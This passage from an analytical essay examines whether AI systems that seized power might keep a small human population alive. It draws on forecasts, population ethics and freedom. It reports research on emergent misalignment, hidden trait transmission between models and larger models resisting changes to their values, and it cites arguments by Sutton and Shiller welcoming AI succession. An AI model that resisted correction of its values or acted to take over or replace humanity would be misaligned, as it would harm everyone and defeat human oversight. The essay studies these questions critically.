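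A model that recommends enslaving humanity may be imitating a villain rather than reporting its own plan, but it would still be dangerous if it also acted like one. The helpful assistant may equally be a learned character, in which case its concern for people would last only as long as further training preserved that character.

These experiments bear on the dispute over Greenblatt's 85% estimate. One of his critics assumed that training would either succeed or leave almost no concern for people. But many models still gave some aligned answers after harmful fine-tuning, so training can leave a mixture of aligned and harmful behavior. A model that is kind in half its answers still differs from a machine that always cares slightly, because it might not be kind when it makes a single irreversible decision.

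### What later systems might inherit

Even if today's models cared about people, the systems that replaced them might not. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to make alignment more durable by changing the text used in the models' initial training. This lowered misalignment at first, but all four models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

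Models can also pass on traits without anyone noticing. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. If AI systems produce much of the training data for their successors, hostility, and perhaps also concern for people, could spread this way.

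Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own values had changed. This is usually a worry because people may need to correct an AI's values. But if a machine already cared slightly about humans, the same resistance to change might lead it to preserve that concern in its successors.

### Results that would change the odds

When a current AI model passes an ordinary test of how it values human life, that is only weak evidence that future machines will care about people, because developers train models to pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that future machines will have slight concern for people. She expects today's models to pass a test 95% of the time if future machines will have that concern, and 90% of the time if they won't. A pass raises her estimate only to 51%, while a failure lowers it to 33% (own arithmetic).

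Stronger evidence would come from long, realistic tasks in which a model could finish faster by harming people its instructions never mentioned. Researchers could vary the gain from half the model's resources to a millionth. Slight concern for people would look more likely if models with no sign that they were in a test kept giving up the small gains, and if their successors did the same after training on unrelated goals. It would look less likely if models spared people only when this required no sacrifice, or only when they seemed to suspect a test.

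Researchers could also let a model choose between the people who already exist and new ones that better fit its preferences. Soares expects that a superintelligence with some concern for humans would choose the replacements. If a model consistently chose them too, survival would be less likely, even if the model valued human life very highly.

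## What experts forecast and what people prefer

No major survey seems to have included a question about how likely it is that machines will hold power while only a few thousand or a few million people survive. Forecasters have estimated the chances that everyone dies, that more than a tenth of humanity dies, or that people permanently lose control. These estimates only loosely limit how likely a small surviving population can be.

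*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three outcomes that surveys often merge: the collapse of civilisation, the loss of a population able to reproduce, and extinction. A survey about the small-population scenario would need a question on each outcome and another on who held power.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk later asked language models the same question.

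The question combines extinction with severe disempowerment, so an answer sets only an upper limit on the chance of a small surviving population. A researcher who answers 10% and counts life in a small kept population as severe disempowerment can't consistently give that outcome more than 10%. She might give it much less if she mostly expects extinction, or a future in which eight billion well-fed people have no say in anything.

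*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. Random groups of them received different versions of the question.

| Version of the question (2023) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 19.4% | 10% |
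| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second version of the question, which names that cause, should get the same probability as the first or a lower one. It got a higher one, as it had in 2022, perhaps because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They cite a much larger effect in another study, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw example odds for rare events gave much lower estimates.

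The 2023 respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. Many arguments that machines will take over depend on that behaviour, so the typical respondent doubted that an important part of those arguments would hold by 2043.

The latest wave, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

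The doubled median makes the change in opinion look bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents raise their estimates. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the respondents represent their field. About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest wave replied, compared with 15% in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarmism. Participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher estimates, and if they were more likely to reply, the averages would be too high. But the survey may include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

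At least some people in those companies are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is far more pessimistic than the median survey answer, which also covers disempowerment and has no time limit.

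*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, asked of people before a Harvard event they had chosen to attend. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress might explain part of the gap between this figure and the 2023 researchers' answers, but self-selection probably explains much of it.

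### The tournament's two thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful here because forecasters considered extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) separately from catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years). The forecasters included specialists in AI and other risks, as well as superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions.

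| Median forecast for 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction forecast divided by catastrophe forecast (own arithmetic) | 25% | 18% |

The specialists thought AI extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the groups roughly agreed on how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. Both sets of medians suggest that at least three-quarters of AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. Greenblatt's personal estimate, a 25% chance of extinction if there is a takeover, is close to the specialists' ratio of extinction to catastrophe.

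These ratios are some evidence that humans would survive, but an AI catastrophe needn't involve machines taking power. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus that killed a billion people and left human governments in charge. The forecasters may have had many such cases in mind, and humans would survive those more easily than a hostile superintelligence.

The forecasts give very little information about how many people would survive. Among the specialists, the two medians differ by nine percentage points, and that gap covers every outcome from 5,000 survivors to about 7.2 billion. If each number of survivors in that range were equally likely, the chance of between 5,000 and ten million survivors would be about one in 8,000. If each tenfold range were equally likely (5,000 to 50,000, 50,000 to 500,000 and so on), it would be about one in 20 (own arithmetic). Nothing in the tournament's results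 favours either assumption, and the two answers differ by a factor of nearly 400.

Even the nine-point difference is only a rough guide, because the difference between two medians usually isn't the median of each person's own difference. The forecasters also disagreed enormously. Leaving out the few who answered zero, the middle 90% of extinction forecasts from AI specialists and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%.

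### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May and June 2026, it asked them again about an AI catastrophe, using nearly the same definition but different assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts.

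| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid column matters more for the small-population scenario, because machines that still need human workers can't easily do without most of humanity. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to adopt protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of the world's people. Others stressed that rapid progress would leave too little time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

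Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counted harm as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing such harm within five years. A single very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these estimates have almost no bearing on whether humanity would shrink to ten million.

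*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of a national security survey, reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Asked separately about deaths, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI killing ten million people or more by 2050.

Those two percentages can't be compared directly, because the first counts people who *expect* an outcome and the second counts people who give it a small but real chance. It would be more useful to know how many deaths the first group expected. Someone who expects a permanent loss of control but few deaths is predicting billions of disempowered people, while someone who also expects mass death could be predicting a small surviving population.

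### What the sceptics deny

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer to addressing a small population. In it, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, some worried and some sceptical, tried to find out why they disagreed. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the human population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

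The worried group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Under the definition they used, half a million people on a permanent reserve would count as a catastrophe. Five million would count only if world output also collapsed, which it wouldn't if economists included what the machines produced. The definition therefore covers only the lower part of the range for a small surviving population. It also groups these cases with extinction, and requires survivors to remain in that state for about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

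The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity by causing a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction. The sceptics may mainly doubt that disaster will come this century. But the longer-term question also covered milder outcomes, such as billions of people living in misery, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the extra 900 years.

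Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's mind. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only one point. Much of the dispute is about what happens long after 2030.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82% of pairs of opposing arguments reached incompatible conclusions. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships.

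The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants will block attempts by other AIs to manipulate them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Koçak and colleagues find that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

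A small surviving population complicates the second of those disagreements, because a failure could leave people alive and still be impossible to undo. Values might also matter more if the debate moved from extinction to a reserve. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, but people might disagree a good deal about whether a comfortable life under machines was acceptable. In the podcast debates about AI companions, which were partly about what counts as real human connection, values and definitions mattered much more than in the debates about extinction.

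The method is limited because about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the language models had to infer. Guests on one podcast may also give different arguments from the wider public.

### What the public fears

In a Yahoo News survey by YouGov in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A larger share, 63%, thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. A September 2026 poll also found that a majority saw AI as a risk to humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

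The two YouGov figures imply that at least 10% of respondents thought a loss of control likely but the destruction of humanity unlikely (own arithmetic). These people seem to expect humans to keep living alongside machines they can't control. The survey doesn't show whether they imagine eight billion survivors or ten thousand, or whether they expect the machines to use their power. The phrase "destroy humanity" is also vague, and some respondents might apply it to a future in which a few million people live in captivity.

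### Which future people would choose

Fear of an outcome doesn't show how someone would rank it against the alternatives. Conn's 2017 list of Tegmark's twelve scenarios ended by inviting readers to say on a website what the future with AI should look like. Anyone who took part chose to visit the site, probably because they were interested in Tegmark's book or in AI, so their answers can't represent the public's views.

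The way the scenarios are described would also have influenced people's choices. In Conn's version, the people in "Zookeeper" lament their fate, while most people under the "Benevolent Dictator" think its strict rule is a good thing. A reader who rejects the first and accepts the second may simply prefer happy people to unhappy ones. A fairer test would keep the number of people, their comforts and their freedoms the same, and vary only who was in charge.

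Pollsters ask the public more often about how to govern AI than about whether machines should succeed humanity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, reported that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. AI researchers were divided over its pace in the latest AI Impacts survey. According to Portfolio, 34% would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. Neither result shows whether people would accept a higher risk of extinction in return for a lower risk of permanent captivity.

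### Is the last step the worst?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how people compare extinction with near-extinction. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. They questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States across several studies.

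Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. Participants who chose the second step were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In the main American study, different groups saw different versions.

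| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Basic version | about 23% |
| The victims are an animal species | about 44% |
| People become unable to have children, and nobody dies | about 47% |
| A reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | about 50% |
| Humanity has a utopian future unless it goes extinct | about 77% |

In the basic version, most people apparently focused on the deaths. If only deaths count, the first step is four times as bad as the second because it kills four times as many people. If ten million out of eight billion people survived, the first step would be about 800 times as bad (own arithmetic). Someone who reasoned this way would see very little difference between a takeover that left a small population and one that left nobody.

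The other versions suggest that many people care about what extinction would prevent once something draws their attention to it. They cared most when the survivors would go on to a utopia. Schubert and colleagues did not test a future in which machines kept the survivors few and powerless. The survivors in their scenarios could rebuild, so participants who thought extinction uniquely bad might have been valuing that recovery rather than the survival of a few humans. If so, learning that the machines would never let the population recover could make the loss of the last survivors seem much less bad to them.

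The version in which people become unable to have children is closer to a slow decline through low birth rates, because in both the population shrinks without anyone being killed. Even in that version, slightly fewer than half of the participants thought losing the last fifth of humanity's fertility was worse than losing the first four-fifths.

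## The value of a few surviving lives

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because most of civilisation's possible history lies ahead. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Most of the people Schubert and colleagues later questioned thought the first 99% of deaths made the bigger difference. Rendall quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%.

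Parfit's reasoning depends on the survivors being able to rebuild. If Earth could support eight billion people for the next billion years, and each person lived for 80 years, there would be about 10¹⁷ future lives. The table shows how many lives each step removes, not counting those lost because fewer people were born while a population regrew (own arithmetic).

| What becomes of the survivors | From peace to a few survivors | From a few survivors to none |
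|---|---|---|
| 1% survive and rebuild to eight billion | 7.9 billion | about 10¹⁷ |
| One million survive, and a keeper holds them at that number for a billion years | about 10¹⁷ | 1.25 × 10¹³ |

If the survivors rebuild, the last step is more than ten million times as bad as the first. If a keeper never lets them grow, the first step destroys nearly all of the future and is about 8,000 times as bad as the last. So Parfit's argument for treating extinction as a uniquely terrible loss also implies that a permanently small population would be nearly as bad as extinction.

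How long the surviving population lasts matters as much as its size. A population of one million that died out after a thousand years would produce about 12.5 million descendants, roughly as many people as are now born worldwide in five weeks.

Parfit thought that people who cared little about the sum of happiness could still share his view if they valued the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and expected the highest achievements to come in future centuries. A million people kept by machines could still write great novels. But the machines would probably make the scientific discoveries first, and the people couldn't make the world just because they wouldn't control what happened in it.

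### Twelve trillion lives

On the total view in population ethics, the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who lives in it. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) defends a view of this kind. On such a view, the survival of a small population looks either enormously valuable or almost worthless, depending on what it is compared with.

A population of one million people who live to 80 needs 12,500 births a year to stay the same size, or 12.5 trillion births over a billion years. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so this population would produce roughly a hundred times as many lives. If those lives were good, then on the total view their loss would be a far greater disaster than any in the past.

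But Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. The reserve would provide 10¹⁵ years, or one part in 10¹⁹ of that total. If the settled universe were a line one light year long, the reserve would be about a millimetre of it (own arithmetic). Bostrom's estimate for minds running on computers is even higher, at 10⁵⁴ years.

A strict follower of the total view would therefore give up the reserve for a one-in-a-quintillion chance of settling the universe, even if everyone would die if the gamble failed. Few people would accept that bet, which is some reason not to decide the matter by the total view alone.

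Parfit believed that most people put a limit on how much value extra lives can add in any one period. A small population that lasted a very long time would do much better under such a limit, because it would add some value in every period, while a crowded galaxy would soon reach the limit. Parfit rejected such limits because nobody wants to put a similar limit on how bad suffering can be. If only the value of good lives is limited, a big enough population is worse than none even if just one person in ten billion suffers. This is a serious objection to applying the limit to a galaxy, but it hardly affects a reserve that never holds more than a million people at once.

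### When the lives are barely worth living

The discussion so far has assumed that the survivors' lives are good. Fanciullo compares extinction with futures in which every life is miserable, barely not worth living, or barely worth living, with no chance of improvement. To apply this comparison to the reserve, suppose a good life scores 50, a miserable life scores −50, and a life exactly between worth living and not worth living scores zero. Extinction also scores zero.

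The last column shows a critical-level view, on which a life improves the world only if its score is above a positive threshold, here 10. Each life adds its score minus 10. The totals are in trillions (own calculations).

| Score of each life | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (good) | 625 | 500 |
| 1 (barely worth living) | 12.5 | −112.5 |
| −1 (barely not worth living) | −12.5 | −137.5 |
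| −50 (miserable) | −625 | −750 |

On the total view, a slight change in how people live can turn a future that is better than extinction into one that is worse. A keeper could cause such a change through a small, permanent flaw in the reserve, such as boredom or a painful disease left uncured. Over a billion years, the flaw would be repeated across 12.5 trillion lives.

The two views differ on the second row. Fanciullo thinks a future of lives barely worth living is plainly better than extinction, and he objects to critical-level views because they imply that it isn't. He also cites a worse problem, the sadistic conclusion. With the numbers above, a trillion miserable lives would score −60 trillion, so the critical-level view would rank them above 12.5 trillion lives all slightly worth living.

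Parfit considered a milder version, in which lives below a certain quality add nothing instead of counting against the outcome. This version doesn't rank a dull but tolerable reserve below extinction, as long as nobody there is miserable. But if one person in ten billion were miserable, the reserve would contain 1,250 miserable people over its billion years, enough to rank it below having no future people. Parfit thought this implausible, though less absurd than the conclusion he was trying to avoid.

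He also described a view on which no number of mediocre lives could be as valuable as one blissful life. On that view, a few thousand blissful people on a reserve would be more valuable than any number of mediocre lives elsewhere. The view is somewhat comforting if the keeper is generous, since lavish care for a few thousand people would take hardly any of the keeper's resources.

The shrinking of humanity is an improvement in itself only on a view that values average wellbeing. Parfit argued against this view by imagining a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile, with French scientists able to make only enough antidote for France. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would have been, because they get no new foreign art or technology. But France was already the best-off country, so the average rises when billions of slightly less fortunate people are never born. Parfit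 called it absurd to consider this outcome better. A keeper that let only the happiest country survive would make the same mistake.

### Counting only people who exist anyway

Many people accept that it is good to make people happy but doubt that it is good to create happy people. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* describes the appeal of the view that one outcome can be better or worse for someone than another only if that person exists in both. If this view is right, never existing would not have been worse for the 12.5 trillion people born on the reserve, and their lives give no reason to prefer the reserve to extinction.

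The only difference between a million survivors and none would then be the lives of the million people alive at the time of the takeover. Killing them too would be a horrifying crime, but about 8,000 times smaller than killing everyone else had been. In a slow decline where nobody dies early, even that difference disappears. The last generation might feel lonely or purposeless, and on this view they would be the only people for whom the end of humanity was bad.

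Most people drawn to this view apply it unevenly. They see no duty to create happy people but a strong duty not to create miserable ones. Under that rule, later generations could make the reserve worse than extinction but never better, however well most of them lived.

The view also has trouble judging how a keeper treats people who aren't born yet. Suppose the keeper lets the reserve's soil and water deteriorate, so that people a thousand years later have poor lives that are still worth living. A different policy would have changed who met whom, and none of those people would have been born. The keeper has therefore made nobody worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He concluded that the objection to such a policy can't rest on harm to particular people, but he never found the principle it should rest on.

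### Humanity as something worth keeping

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, but extinction would mean that nobody outlives them. Several philosophers think this matters for reasons beyond the wellbeing of future people.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. According to Fanciullo, Frick compares humanity to great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature, which people should be disposed to preserve. Samuel Scheffler likewise thinks that some reasons to continue the chain of generations don't depend only on adding up the good in future lives. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that earlier people made sacrifices for their descendants, and that those sacrifices were worthwhile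 only if the descendants exist and have lives worth living.

Population size matters much less on these views than on the total view. A language with ten thousand speakers is still alive, and a species with ten thousand members isn't extinct. If humanity is valuable in a similar way, the first few thousand survivors preserve most of that value, and the next eight billion people add mainly the worth of their own lives. Final value is therefore the best reason to think a small surviving population would be much better than none, even if it never recovered.

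But survival alone may not be enough. Frick says humanity's value is a reason to keep it flourishing, not to have it "grimly" soldier on. It is also unclear what has to survive. According to *‘Humanity’*, most people, when pressed, don't believe humanity is just all living humans. If it also includes human institutions and traditions, a keeper could preserve the species while letting much of humanity disappear.

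Fanciullo argues that these additional values can't be weighed sensibly against wellbeing. Suppose the reserve's 12.5 trillion lives all start just below the level at which life is worth living, and are improved one at a time until all are just above it. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival has extra value has to say at what point the reserve becomes better than extinction. If that happens only once the good lives balance the bad ones, the extra value is worth no more than one slightly improved life. If it happens earlier, Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose the point, such as five trillion improved lives rather than four.

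A defender could answer that over part of the range neither outcome is better. Parfit similarly thought that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. Fanciullo replies that that part of the range must still begin and end somewhere, and that any choice of end points would be just as arbitrary.

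This shows that there is no exact amount of wellbeing that humanity's survival is worth. The same is true of most things people value, though. Someone who can't say how many broken legs are worth risking to save a cathedral needn't conclude that the cathedral is worth nothing. Fanciullo is more convincing about extreme cases. If every life on the reserve were miserable and always would be, it is hard to see how any final value could be great enough to make survival better than extinction.

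Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even if something more valuable could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their own relationship to it, and in either case a better substitute doesn't make up for losing it. Soares described a superintelligence that would replace existing humans with facsimiles it preferred. Cohen's argument is a reason to object to this, even if the facsimiles were happier and kinder than the people they replaced.

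Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, replies that many of Cohen's examples fit the aim of producing the most value, as long as a thing's history can add to its value. An old painting may be worth more than a finer new one because of what happened to it. Humanity has a long history, which includes building the machines, so this reply would also favour keeping some of the original humans. It protects them less than Cohen's view does, because a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh the value of their history.

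### If machines take humanity's place

These comparisons leave out the machines. An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who fears only final extinction, and who counts machines as successors, might not mind much whether a machine civilisation kept a million humans or none.

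Moravec came close to that attitude. He predicted that intelligent machines would gently eliminate people, and he called the machines humanity's "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone. In a talk called *The future of AI*, he recommended embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" as the next step in the universe's development.

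In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave four reasons to expect succession by AIs or by people enhanced with AI: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose whether to see such AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

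Sutton's four steps are about whether succession will happen, and it could be a disaster even if all four are right. He accepts that some outcomes would be bad, and he wants any change to be voluntary, which rules out a violent takeover. Patel pointed out that calling AIs part of the human family doesn't settle much, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He compared guiding AIs to raising children, since parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to give them good values.

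Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, offers a moral argument for succession. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. He then reasons as follows:

1. It is wrong to impose great harm on future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also changes who those generations are.
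2. There is no good way to separate this duty from a duty to give them great benefits when the cost to us is small.
3. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently.
4. Humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

The third step is supported more by the efficiency of artificial people than by any human failing. If an artificial person could live as well as a human on one watt, the 10 kilowatts that might support one human would support ten thousand artificial people (own arithmetic).

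Shiller rules out force and suicide, and instead imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial beings to keep the final one company. To those who would miss the diversity that humans bring, he replies that it would fit the spirit of his proposal to keep "a token number of human beings around in small communities". If a species has value of its own, he doubts that preserving that value takes more than a token number. He accepts a small surviving population only as a concession, but the idea that a few members are enough also makes Frick's view favourable to one.

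Shiller admits that some readers will take his paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The assumption about consciousness is the most doubtful. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book, Soares and Yudkowsky write that a superintelligence might have no experiences, and that even if it had some, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other happy beings. A parable by Soares ends with galaxies full of elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. The machine that put them on never felt anything and has since taken itself apart.

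Soares and Yudkowsky want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They say they care about minds of any kind, and they don't oppose successors as such. But they think a machine built in haste would probably have no interest in variety or in other beings' lives, and would use up the space where better successors could have lived.

Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would condemn any future in which people became very different from today's, since human descendants will also change in unpredictable ways. One reader answered that joy and other valuable things survive when beings who value them deliberately create others who value them too. Random changes to an engine's blueprint nearly always ruin the engine, while an engineer's changes may not. Hanson told another reader that if people could predict the broad features of an AI's values, though not the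 details, they could build AIs with features they liked. The dispute is therefore partly about how well training works, which a theory of value can't settle.

Doubt about whether machines are conscious makes a small human population more important. If the machines have rich and happy lives, a million humans add very little to total wellbeing, but if the machines feel nothing, those humans and any remaining animals are the only beings whose lives can go well or badly. An observer who couldn't tell which was true would have good reason to keep them.

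Some people would want humans to survive even if the machines were certainly conscious and happier. The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's side, and Shiller compares attachment to one's species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought the comparison was a mistake. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. He thought that if a human agreed with the aliens, it would be reasonable to ask which side that person was on. Similarly, parents don't have to justify rescuing their own child before a cleverer one.

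This kind of loyalty becomes ugly when it is an excuse to mistreat outsiders, and it wouldn't justify enslaving conscious machines to keep humans comfortable. But declining to be replaced is a much more modest demand, and people can make it without claiming to be better than machines. Danaher suggests in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that human-like machines could also give today's lives meaning by carrying on after people die. Someone might welcome such offspring and still want human grandchildren.

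However, Williams's question has a different answer for a machine that is keeping humans alive. If the machine valued its own kind as people value theirs, loyalty would give it no reason to keep humans alive, unless it counted its makers as family.

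## Freedom and culture under machine keepers

The survivors could have long, safe and comfortable lives, but only while their keeper allowed it. Philosophers disagree about how bad this dependence would be if the keeper were kind. Their answers affect what rules a keeper should set and what it could do to preserve human culture.

### Why a kind keeper would still be a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that living as the pets of friendly machines would be bad because people would no longer be free. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which belongs to a tradition called republicanism. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts that tradition with negative liberty, Isaiah Berlin's term for the absence of obstacles to what someone wants to do. A slave whose master never gives him orders has a good deal of negative liberty, but republicans consider him unfree because the master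 could start giving orders at any time. Pettit illustrates the same point with a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes.

Pettit's word for this condition is domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary when the person on the receiving end has no control over it, even if it is for her own good. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks Sparrow's argument into steps, roughly as follows:

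1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that could interfere arbitrarily in their choices would dominate them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could do that.
5. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow considers three ways friendliness might make the fourth step false. The machine might interfere only when this served people's interests, but a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask people what they want and then do it. Governments do this too, but citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Or its designers might make it incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts they could, and wonders whether a machine with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable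 of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free people can look one another in the eye because none of them needs to grovel to anyone else. People whose air supply depended on a machine's goodwill would have good reason to flatter it.

The argument is mainly a reason not to build such a machine. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Nobody should board, but passengers already on a hijacked plane should still hope to land safely. Similarly, someone can agree with Sparrow and still think life under a keeper would be much better than extinction.

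### Parents, states and nature

One objection is that people already live under powers they can't control, and many of those powers do them good. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because taking away all their unchecked power would also take away care and intimacy. Parents should therefore dominate as little as they can. But children grow up, and in the meantime a teacher or a court can step in if their parents are cruel. Humans under a keeper would never outgrow its control, and might have nobody else to turn to. Luck doesn't claim that adults need a machine's supervision the way children need their parents'.

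States can also take people's money and lock them up. Pettit answers that laws don't dominate citizens who share control over them. Many governments give citizens far less control than that, and people within range of a foreign country's nuclear missiles are at the mercy of leaders they can't vote out. So domination is common, and people can still live good lives under it. But a keeper with robots wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, whereas human rulers need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey.

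On Pettit's account, only an agent can dominate people, so an earthquake can kill them but, having no will, cannot dominate them. Suppose that machines overlook a remote village, whose people live exactly as their grandparents did. If the machines could destroy the village whenever they chose, then on this account they dominate the villagers, even if the villagers have never heard of them. This is an odd result, because it is hard to see what the villagers have lost so far, apart from security.

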